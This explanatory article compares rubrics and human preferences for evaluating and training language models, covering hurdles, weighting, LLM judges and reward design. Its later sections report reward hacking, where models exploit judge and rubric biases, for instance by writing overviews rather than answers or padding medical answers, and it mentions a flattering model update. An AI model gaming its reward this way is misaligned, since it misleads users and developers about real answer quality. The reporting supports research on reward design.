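An explicit instruction isn't always a hard requirement. *OpenRubrics* (2025) has a language model mark every direct command about length, format or style as non-negotiable, which is too simple. *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025), a test of chatbots' everyday advice, gives a more careful example. A user asks for two laptops with at least 512 GB of storage for no more than $800. The rubric makes only the price a "hurdle", a criterion that an answer must meet to earn any points. The number of laptops and the storage are ordinary criteria, although the user asked for both.

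The ACE rubrics, written by experts, average 1.3 hurdles among 7.3 criteria. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026), a language model wrote the rubrics, and 56% of the criteria were "hard rules", the paper's term for hard requirements. The tasks were different, so the higher share may have been appropriate, but a requester should double-check a list that makes most of its items grounds for rejection.

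### Reporting the results separately

Keeping the two results separate loses no information. Although preferences rank the legal texts better than rubrics do, Yang and colleagues still consider rubrics useful for explaining and auditing a result.

Separate scores also show differences that a total hides. *EcomWriteBench* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on writing for online shops, with LLM judges giving most of the scores. The top four models were within 0.05 points overall on a ten-point scale. Among them, GPT-5.6-Sol was strongest on fidelity and logic, and GLM-5.3 on content and style. A shop that mainly needs lively product descriptions might choose a different model from one that needs accurate delivery notices.

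Separate results don't settle which system to choose. Suppose system X passes 95% of the criteria and wins 48% of comparisons against a common baseline, while system Y passes 80% and wins 56%. A buyer who must pick one still has to weigh the two results against each other, and may not disclose how they did it.

In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) use the term "silent value completion" for giving a verdict that depends on a trade-off nobody has declared. They tested LLM judges on 200 pairs of answers in which each answer was better on at least one criterion, and showed every pair in both orders. They did not tell the judges how to weigh the criteria. GPT-6.1-sol still picked a winner in 176 of the 400 cases, and in 119 of those it did not state the assumption behind its choice.

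When instructed to name a winner only if one answer was at least as good as the other on every criterion and better on at least one, the model correctly named no winner in all 400 cases. The required output format also changed, so the new rule may not explain the whole difference. Pan and colleagues did not run this test on people, who may also make trade-offs without saying so.

### Adding the results together

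A weighted sum makes the trade-off explicit:

combined score = w × pass rate + (1 − w) × win rate

The weight on the rubric, w, is between 0 and 1. X scores 0.48 + 0.47w and Y scores 0.56 + 0.24w. The scores are equal when 0.23w = 0.08, so X scores higher only if w is above about 0.35.

| Weight on the rubric | X | Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.574 | 0.608 | Y |
| 0.35 | 0.645 | 0.644 | almost level |
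| 0.50 | 0.715 | 0.680 | X |

The systems and their texts are the same in every row, so only the weight affects the ranking there. Rescaling the measures can also change the ranking. If the evaluator first rescales each measure so that the better system gets 1 and the worse one 0, X scores w and Y scores 1 − w, so X needs a weight above 0.5 to rank first. With a weight of 0.4, X ranks first on the original scale and Y ranks first on the new one.

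Noise in the votes also affects the result. If each win rate comes from 500 independent comparisons, Y's true advantage could plausibly be from 2 to 14 percentage points. The weight at which the lead changes would then be between about 0.11 and 0.49.

The best argument for a weighted sum is that anyone who disagrees with the weight can change it and recalculate. A weighted sum also suits soft criteria, where a strength can make up for a weakness. But adding up the criteria within a rubric also makes the result depend on the weights. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a student asks how to get to campus. One answer gives two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while the other recommends a single option in at most 12 words. The first answer meets two of the four criteria, and the second meets the other two. If the criteria met by the first answer have weights of 0.35 each and the others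 0.15 each, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights reverses the result.

Weighting all criteria equally can also distort the score. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes two answers to a question about the capital of France. The wrong answer scores higher because it has a heading and a friendly closing, each of which counts as much as being correct. Overlapping criteria cause a similar error by counting the same merit several times. The paper proposes having a language model compare the criteria in pairs, then calculating weights from the results. These weights may be more sensible, but they are still the model's estimate of what the requester cares about.

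### Agreeing on a range of weights

People who can't agree on one weight may still agree on a range. Pan and colleagues recommend declaring a system the winner only if it leads at every weight in that range. If a buyer and an editor agree that the rubric should count for between 0.4 and 0.6 on the original scale, X wins. If their range runs from 0.2 to 0.5, neither system wins until they narrow it or collect other evidence.

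Pan and colleagues tested weighted combinations of criteria on 30,425 chatbot comparisons in which people had judged four criteria and chosen an overall winner. In 78.0% of the comparisons, one chatbot was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, so any positive weights gave the same winner. Excluding overall ties, that winner differed from the person's choice only 0.9% of the time. Restricting each weight to between 0.20 and 0.40 determined the winner in another 2.5% of comparisons, but these results were less reliable, differing from the person's choice 3.9% of the time.

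These low rates depend on using a person's own scores. In another dataset, four people judged each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also gave an overall preference. Pan and colleagues examined 2,707 judgements in which no trade-off was necessary. The rater's overall choice conflicted with their own criterion scores in 0.6% of them. When Pan and colleagues replaced those scores with the average of the other three raters' scores, the conflict rate rose to 28.8%.

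No weighting of the criteria could have prevented this, because one answer was at least as good on every one. Much of the conflict between rubrics and preferences may therefore come from different people scoring the criteria differently. The halo effect may also make the 0.6% artificially low.

### Rejecting texts that fail a hard requirement

A weighted sum of the two results allows good style to make up for a failure that makes a text unusable. Rejecting unusable texts first prevents this, and if human preference then decides among the remaining texts, no weights are needed.

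Suppose the rubric for X and Y has five equally weighted criteria, one of which is a hard requirement. X fails 5% of criteria, or one for every four texts on average. Y fails 20%, or one per text. The pass rates don't show which criteria failed, and the ranking can depend on that. The table counts every text that fails the hard requirement as a loss, because it is unusable. It assumes that the baseline always meets the requirement and that raters, who didn't check it, preferred the unusable texts as often as the others.

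| Texts that fail the hard requirement | X's win rate | Y's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 56% |
| 25% of X's and none of Y's | 36% | 56% |
| None of X's and 30% of Y's | 48% | 39% |

In the second row, X passes 95% of criteria, but a quarter of its texts are unusable. A weighted sum that gives the rubric a weight of 0.6 would still put X slightly ahead. In the third row, X leads on both measures, so no weight could put Y first.

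The calculation changes if the user can discard failed drafts and ask for new ones. With a 30% failure rate, Y needs an average of 1.4 drafts for each usable text, and raters still prefer those texts 56% of the time. If extra drafts take little time and money, Y may be the better choice.

Hurdles also keep irrelevant answers from earning points. Without a hurdle, *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* would give credit for an item under $50 even if it was not the product the shopper wanted.

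The drawback is that one wrong check can eliminate a good text. If a summary has to pass three judged criteria and the judge is right 95% of the time on each, a summary that meets all three has only about an 86% chance of passing. ACE reports an average standard deviation of 16.4 percentage points in scores when the same model ran the same task eight times, and attributes this partly to hurdles.

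A program should therefore check hard requirements wherever possible. In an example from Liu and Wang, an answer had to contain the letter "p" at least 15 times. An LLM judge that could run code counted 16 in one answer and 13 in the other, and chose correctly all six times. Another LLM judge with essentially the same criterion could only read the answers, and it chose the wrong one every time.

### Between rejection and addition

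*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of AI coding agents, has "gates", which are conditions that no other merit can offset, and ordinary criteria, which add up to a score. It also has a useful category in between, "blockers", which cap the score if they fail, for example at 0.60. An editor could cap the score in the same way for a summary that omits an important caveat but is still worth something to a reader.

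Liu and Wang put hard rules first without rejecting anything:

score = number of hard rules met + (average score on other criteria / 101)

The other criteria are scored from 0 to 100, so the second part is always less than 1. A dull text that meets two hard rules scores at least 2, while a text that meets one and is otherwise perfect scores 1.99. The formula can still rank texts when they all break a rule, but wrongly classifying a criterion as a hard rule can seriously distort the ranking. If someone has listed the ban on bullets as a hard rule, removing the bullets counts for more than any improvement in clarity.

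Dhole and colleagues proposed a more flexible solution in August 2026. They had language models translate rubrics into short computer programs, which can include the prerequisites and overrides that plain addition leaves out.

They tested nine versions on each of three collections of paired texts. The best version picked the preferred text in 91% of pairs of arguments and 75% of pairs of chatbot answers, compared with 76% and 62% for an LLM judge applying the written rubrics. On medical answers, the best version reached only 53%, about the same as chance. The simplest versions were up to 192 times faster on average.

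The results don't show that better logic explains the gains. The programs could use conditions within a criterion, but Dhole and colleagues still added up the scores for different criteria. Picking the best of nine versions after seeing the results also overstates how well the programs perform. Programs can contain mistakes too. One listed a maximum of 20 points, but its parts added up to only 19.

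### Giving preferences an absolute scale

Preferences alone can't show whether either text is good enough. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combined preferences with ratings to address this problem for 150 Chinese paintings. Five experts in each of three categories of painting rated every work from 1 to 5 and also compared pairs.

The experts agreed more closely when comparing than when rating, with average agreement of 0.795 and 0.697 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Zhao and colleagues therefore let the preferences determine the order. They then used the paintings whose ratings the experts largely agreed on as anchors:

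final score = 1 + 4 / (1 + exp(−(a × strength + b)))

Strength is calculated from the comparisons, and software fits a and b so that the anchors' scores are close to their ratings. Every painting then has a score between 1 and 5. Two ways of calculating strength gave almost the same final scores, but both used the same anchors, so an error in the anchors would affect both.

The same method could work for trial summaries. Editors would rate a few summaries that are clearly poor, acceptable or excellent, and readers' comparisons would place the others between them. But the painting experts were judging the same qualities both times. A rubric that counts words measures something different from what readers want, so fitting both to one scale would hide the conflict between them without resolving it.

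### Using the rubric to guide comparisons

Raters can also read the rubric and then choose the better text without adding up points. Yang and colleagues suggest this but have not tested it. Raters can use the rubric to check facts and limits they might otherwise overlook, and they can still judge how the criteria affect one another or reward a merit that isn't listed.

A bad rubric can mislead them, however, as the model-written ones may have done in the *RubricBench* experiment.

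LLM judges may also simply choose the answer that wins on more criteria. Pan and colleagues gave six judges lists showing which of two answers was better on each criterion, and told them not to decide by majority. In 577 cases, the judges named a winner without justification and named the same one when the order of the answers changed. In all of these cases, they chose the answer that won on more criteria.

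Once raters have seen the rubric, their preferences are no longer independent evidence about it. An evaluator who wants to measure the conflict rate should have raters vote once before seeing the rubric and again afterwards. This takes longer, but it shows how many choices the rubric changed.

### Learning criteria or weights from preferences

Evaluators can estimate the weights from people's choices instead of guessing them. Liang and colleagues did this with preferences from people who work in retail. They used 37 criteria, applying only the relevant ones to each of 69 writing tasks. Software then looked for non-negative weights that would give the preferred text the higher total.

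| Method | Agreement with preferences on new requests |
|---|---|
| One overall score from LLM judges | 78.54% |
| Separate criteria, equal weights | 82.52% |
| Separate criteria, one set of learned weights for all tasks | 85.15% |
| Separate criteria, learned weights for each task | 88.96% |

Scoring the criteria separately helped, and so did learning the weights. Learned weights also helped on tasks with no preference data, but only by about two percentage points. The study kept only pairs on which the annotators were unanimous, so agreement would probably be lower on closer pairs.

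The weights varied sensibly between tasks. Style counted most in user reviews, while structure and format counted most in food-delivery recommendations, which have to fit a fixed display. But fitting the display is a hard requirement, so even a large weight may be too lenient on a recommendation that doesn't fit at all.

A few choices aren't enough to learn weights reliably. Pan and colleagues used up to four earlier choices from each of 80 raters to narrow the range of possible weights. This settled 110 more comparisons, but the result was wrong in 15.1% of the 106 where the rater had an overall preference.

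Preferences can also teach a model which criteria to write. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) argues that criteria learned this way are better than a hidden scoring model because people can read and edit them. Lv and colleagues rewarded a model whenever its rubric gave the preferred research report the higher score. Their method reached 65.68% accuracy, compared with 71.4% agreement between experts.

Most of the improvement came from training on the preferences. A version trained only on preferences reached 64.81%, while one trained only on another language model's evaluations of its rubrics reached 61.50%.

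### The circularity problem

A rubric fitted to preferences can't serve as an independent check on them. If readers prefer padded summaries, the fitted rubric will tend to give brevity little or no weight, so the conflict rate will fall even though the summaries are still padded.

Selecting training data can have the same effect. *CDRRM* (2026) keeps a generated rubric only if a language model that applies it picks the text people preferred. If readers chose a summary with a false caveat, a rubric that exposed the error would fail this test.

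Liu and Wang trained a model to write rubrics from the request alone. They then trained it further, rewarding it when its rubric gave the preferred answer the higher score. The table compares the two versions on requests that test whether a model follows instructions. F1 measures how closely the criteria match those that experts wrote, and 1 is a perfect match.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
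| Match with experts' criteria (F1) | 0.463 | 0.381 |
| Share of criteria that are hard rules | 66.1% | 52.5% |
| Agreement with human preferences | 61.0% | 62.1% |

The rubrics lost explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, and gained general ones, such as accuracy. If both answers are in Spanish, a rule requiring Spanish can't help predict which one people prefer, so the training did little to preserve it. The rule is still essential for judging the next answer, which might be in English.

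Even the first model depended partly on preferences. Liu and Wang removed training examples in which the rubric score contradicted the preference label, as it did in about a fifth of the original pairs. Many of these disagreements were probably errors by the rubric or the judge. But the filter also removed examples in which the label was wrong, and some of the labels came from AI.

Circularity is a problem only if the rubric has to catch readers' mistakes as well as predict what they will like. In that case, the requester should set the hard requirements before fitting the rubric to readers' preferences, and those preferences should affect only the weights of soft criteria. Learning the weights from readers who have checked the facts also helps. The final test should use evidence other than those preferences, such as doctors' treatment choices.

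### What an evaluation report should disclose

A reader of the evaluation should be able to see which decisions produced the ranking and reverse them if necessary.

| Disclose | Reason |
|---|---|
| Each criterion's type, who set it, and whether they had already seen the texts | Evaluators can otherwise write a rule that favours a particular text |
| Whether a program, a person or an LLM judge applied each criterion | Each makes different mistakes |
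| What raters saw and what question they answered | Raters can't penalise a breach of a limit they don't know about |
| The share of texts that fail each hard requirement | An average pass rate can hide unusable texts |
| The win rate, the baseline, the number of votes and the treatment of ties | A win rate means little without them |
| Any weights, and the weight at which the ranking changes | Readers may value the results differently |
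| Whether preferences influenced the criteria or weights | Agreement is then weaker evidence that the rubric is valid |
| The conflict rate and its main causes | The causes indicate whether to change the rubric, the raters' task or the text |

The conflict rate also needs a rule for nearly equal scores. In *ReFigBench* (2026), an automatic judge's scores matched people's choices only about half the time when the scores differed by less than two points, and 87.0% of the time when they differed by more than ten. The benchmark therefore treats gaps below two points as ties. It tested scientific figures, so evaluators of text would have to find their own cutoff.

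For example, evaluators might report that they compared 400 pairs of summaries and set aside 60 with nearly equal rubric scores. Raters preferred the lower-scoring summary in 85 of the other 340, a conflict rate of 25%. The evaluators then ran the diagnostic checks on a random sample of 50 conflicts. In 17 the rubric had left out something readers reasonably valued, in 11 the preference disappeared with new raters, in 9 the raters had missed a factual error, and in 6 a check was wrong. The remaining 7 were real conflicts between a requirement and what readers wanted. The evaluators should revise the rubric first, because its omissions caused more of the conflicts than the raters' mistakes did.

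## What happens when preferences and rubrics are used to train a model?

A model trained on a score gets better at whatever the score rewards, including things it rewards by mistake. In two 2026 experiments, models trained on rubrics earned higher rubric scores, but LLM judges without those rubrics rated their medical answers worse. Combining several rewards can reduce this problem, though there is little evidence yet on whether readers prefer the resulting text.

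### Why training magnifies a mistake

Wrongly scoring one summary above another is a single error in an evaluation, but in training it can affect everything the model writes afterwards. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several drafts for each request, and a scorer gives each draft a number, called the reward. Training then makes drafts with above-average rewards more likely. If the scorer gives slightly too much credit for length, longer drafts get above-average rewards a little more often, so the next batch is longer, and the longest drafts in that batch are favored again.

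*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats an LLM judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Random scoring errors raise the scores of good and bad drafts about equally, so they mostly cancel out over thousands of drafts. When scores are consistently biased towards one feature, the model can raise its reward by producing more of that feature without writing any better. Researchers call this reward hacking. The model doesn't have to intend it, and training can uncover the kind of loophole that Roy and colleagues had to ask a language model to look for.

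Rewards based on people's preferences have the same problem, as the flattering GPT-4o update suggests. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that training on a learned preference reward helps only up to a point. After that, according to the summary in *RubricArmor* (2026), scores from a separate reward model used as the standard began to fall.

### Where the reward comes from

People can't vote on every draft, so developers train a reward model to predict their votes. It gives each text a score, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and developers adjust it until the texts people chose usually score higher than the ones they rejected. *RLMR* (2025), a method for training models in creative writing, used a reward model trained on 200,000 human choices between two responses. A reward model can score drafts that nobody has read, but its scores are less reliable when those drafts differ a lot from the ones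 people compared. Training a writing model on these scores tends to produce such drafts.

A rubric reward is the score an LLM judge gives each draft against a rubric, and it needs no votes. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each request, usually with a good answer to consult. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3.

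### Adding, multiplying and withholding

Developers can combine the two rewards in several ways, and the choice affects what the model learns. Suppose a model in training wrote the drug-trial summaries A and B as two drafts, and each draft's preference reward equals its win rate, 30% for A and 70% for B. The last column shows a version of B that keeps the caveat but has 150 words and no bullets. Suppose also that readers like this version as much as the original.

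| Reward | A | B | B, edited to follow the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reward | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Rubric score | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Average of the two | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Product of the two | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Preference reward, but zero above 150 words | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 |

Every method of combining the rewards gives the edited version the highest reward, so the model will learn from such a version if it ever writes one. Until then, averaging and withholding give A the higher reward, while multiplying gives it to B.

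Under averaging, an even longer B with a preference reward of 0.85 would score 0.675 and overtake A. Multiplying cuts B's reward in half, but B still scores higher because its preference reward is more than twice A's. Only withholding the reward from drafts over 150 words makes the limit absolute. But if every draft is over the limit, they all get zero and the model learns nothing from that request, even if one draft has 155 words and another has 400.

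*RLMR* has a language model pass a piece of creative writing only if it meets every constraint, on the grounds that meeting only some is as bad as failing completely.

The scores also need a common scale. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) converts a rubric score, an overall quality score and a code-checked score to values between 0 and 1 before combining them. Without this step, reward model scores that range from −10 to 10 could outweigh rubric scores that never exceed 1.

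### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

In 2024, OpenAI researchers added rules to a reward based on human preferences, to make a chatbot refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. Relying on these preferences had caused problems. For example, when annotators ranked answers to requests about self-harm, some favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries.

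Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, calculated the reward as

total reward = preference reward + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Each f is a feature of the answer, such as a language model's estimate of the probability that the answer contains a short apology or criticises the user. To find the weights, the researchers generated four answers to each request and ranked them by OpenAI's rules. For a request the model should refuse, the four might be an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the forbidden content. Software then chose weights that made the total reward reproduce this ranking. This gave the rules enough weight to outweigh that preference reward when necessary. A preference reward with different biases would need different weights.

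Members of the research team judged answers from three models without knowing which model had written each one. F1 combines the two percentages.

| Training reward | Avoided unsafe content | Answered acceptable requests | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences for helpfulness | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| The same, plus human preferences about safety | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| Preferences for helpfulness, plus rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

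The model trained on safety preferences refused far more acceptable requests than the one trained with rules. The rule-trained model's lead over the one trained on helpfulness preferences alone is small enough to be due to chance. The test measured only whether answers followed the safety policy. The researchers who judged the answers knew that policy well, so other readers might not have preferred the same ones.

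### Rubrics and checklists in 2025

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions. Training it with rubrics raised its scores on HealthBench, a test with rubrics written by physicians, by up to 31% compared with training on a judge's overall mark from 1 to 10. The gain on difficult multiple-choice science questions was up to 7%.

The multiple-choice result is smaller but more convincing, because those questions have known answers. The LLM judge that supplied the training rewards, GPT-4o-mini, also graded HealthBench, so any bias it had would have helped the trained model in both training and testing.

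*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares the two kinds of reward more directly. Its authors generated checklists for 130,000 real requests and used them to choose the better of two answers for training. They also made these choices with Skywork, a leading reward model. The model trained on Skywork's choices did much better on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, but worse on the code-checked rules of Zhou and colleagues. Under the strict check, the share of requests for which the model followed every rule fell from 72.5% to 68.0% with Skywork, compared with 72.6% with checklists.

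In this case, training a model on preferences led to answers that did better in general chat but broke more rules. The violations may have been minor, because the Skywork-trained model improved slightly, from 75.0% to 75.8%, under the looser check, which ignores formatting marks and opening or closing lines.

In early experiments with checklists, models sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself, apparently because an overview could satisfy the checklist. The researchers therefore added a maximum-weight criterion to every checklist, requiring a direct response without irrelevant material. They also averaged each program's verdict with the LLM judge's score, so even an exact check couldn't enforce a hard requirement. If a program gave an overlong text 0 and the judge gave it 80, the text would still get 40 for length.

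### When rubric scores rise and answers get worse

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) investigated how such training goes wrong, separating the judge's errors from the rubric's. Three of them had earlier worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*.

To measure the judge's errors, the researchers checked criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of these that three stronger LLM judges unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% during medical training. With a better training judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was giving credit when only one of two required elements was present. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a similar fault, with judges giving high scores to empty assurances or generic safety advice when the required content is missing.

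The rubric's errors persisted even with a better judge. The three strong judges preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of requests when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. On scales from 1 to 7, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% went to accuracy or to leaving things out. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than every way it could mislead or ramble. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this explanation rests on correlations, and they trained each version only once.

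*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests another explanation, that when criteria are added up, an answer can make up for failing the important one by meeting easy ones. The table shows results for a small model trained on medical requests. The first score uses the same kind of rubric as the training. The second uses criteria that physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training, such as whether an answer includes a clear instruction to seek emergency care.

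| Training reward | Rubric score | Held-out physicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same, with answers limited to half the length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| The same criteria in groups, with credit only if a whole group is met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score from a judge who reads the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 35.0 | 36.8 |

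The model trained on the sum answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that request. Shorter answers barely helped. Grouping the same criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss, so summing them seems to cause part of the problem. But every trained version still scored well below the untrained model, so Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation may also hold.

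The researchers also found that they could detect the fault before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recalculated the rewards. With the summed reward, naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice subtracted only 0.9, less than the typical effect of a harmless paraphrase. Anyone who plans to train on a rubric could run the same test first.

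In the same experiments, however, rubric training improved writing on held-out criteria, and two LLM judges working without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model's writing. The researchers don't know why the results for writing differed from those for medicine. Neither study had human readers judge the trained models.

### Meta's training results

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized model, to write missing sections of scientific papers. In the first round, they used the rubrics they had revised until published sections scored higher than model-written ones. They then revised the rubrics again to target the trained model's remaining weaknesses, and trained on both sets. They kept a third set for testing.

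The table shows the scores from an LLM judge that took no part in the training. The published sections' score is set at 10.

| Model | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After the first round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After the second round | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

After the first round, the model scored higher than the published sections on the rubrics it had trained on, but far lower than the untrained model on the second set. The researchers had designed the second set to expose the trained model's faults, so a low score was likely. Still, the untrained model scored 10.4 on it, which suggests that training had introduced those faults. GPT-5.6, which had no such training, scored 11.5. The second set seems to measure the trained model's particular faults better than it measures good writing in general.

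The second round repaired the damage. The best evidence of real improvement is the rise from 8.4 to 9.6 on the third set, which was not used in training. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 9.6 on that set.

One round of training raised the rubric score for stories from 2.8 to 8.2. The same method raised the score for Wikipedia articles only from 2.7 to 4.0, possibly because the training judge was too weak to identify good articles.

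Li and colleagues also did their own blind comparison of texts from the trained and untrained models. They preferred the trained model's writing 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers and 19 to 1 on stories. These margins are unlikely to be due to chance, since the lowest plausible preference rates among these readers are 67% and 76%, well above 50%. The bigger problem is that the readers had invented the method, so they knew which faults they had trained the model to avoid and could look for them even without labels. They also compared the trained model's text only with the untrained model's, so the results don't show that readers like it as much as published writing.

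### A code-checked reward for style

Training on the story rubric reward alone had the side effect of lengthening the model's sentences from an average of 13.4 words to 27.1, compared with 17.1 in the human stories. The rubrics apparently did not discourage longer sentences.

Li and colleagues corrected this with a program that measures 12 features of the text, including sentence length, paragraphs and punctuation, and compares them with the human continuation of the same story. A feature gets full marks if it is within one standard deviation of the human value. Its score then falls steadily to a minimum at four standard deviations, whether the value is too high or too low. The final reward is

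final reward = rubric reward × average score of the 12 features

| | Human | Untrained | Rubric reward only | Rubric × code reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Average feature score | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

The program brought the worst distortions much closer to human writing without lowering the rubric score. Its correction is mild because one extreme feature can lower the reward by at most a twelfth. The overall feature score ended only slightly above the untrained model's.

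Li and colleagues do not report testing whether readers prefer the corrected stories. The stories that won 19 to 1 apparently came from the version without the code reward, so its long sentences did not deter those readers.

Multiplying scores can also enforce a length limit. Li and colleagues' rubric scores include a length factor that gives full credit between 88% and 115% of the target length, then falls to zero over a further 20%. With a target of 150 words, a text of 132 to 172 words would get full credit for length, while B, at 210 words, would score zero however good it was otherwise.

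### Keeping some checks out of training

Testing a model on criteria held out of training has revealed harm that the training score did not show. In a repeat of the medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the model's score on the physicians' held-out criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 training steps, while its score on the training rubric rose.

Scores from a held-out judge can provide a similar warning. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has the training judge and a stronger one from another model family grade the same answers every 20 steps. A consistently generous judge would give higher scores throughout, but that wouldn't explain why its scores rise while the other judge's fall. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment with the weaker judge, scores on HealthBench peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450, although the training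 reward was still rising. Comparing judges does not reveal biases they share.

The method that gives *Rubric Dropout* its name leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to adapt to one fixed list. But each criterion can return at a later step, so none remains an independent test.

There is less evidence on holding out human judgements. Lv and colleagues tested their rubric-writing model on human preferences that they had kept out of its training. This test measures how well the rubrics predict readers' choices between existing reports, but not whether readers will like the reports of a model trained on those rubrics, which may learn to score well through faults that no existing report contains. Mu and colleagues and Li and colleagues had people judge the trained models' text, but in both studies those people belonged to the research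 team.

A held-out check also becomes less independent once developers use it to decide when to stop training or which version to keep. Li and colleagues report the scores of their strongest version on papers. If they chose it by its results on all three sets of rubrics, the third set influenced the choice, and 9.6 may be slightly too high. Developers can avoid this by choosing a version with one set of criteria and readers, then judging it with another set that they use only once.
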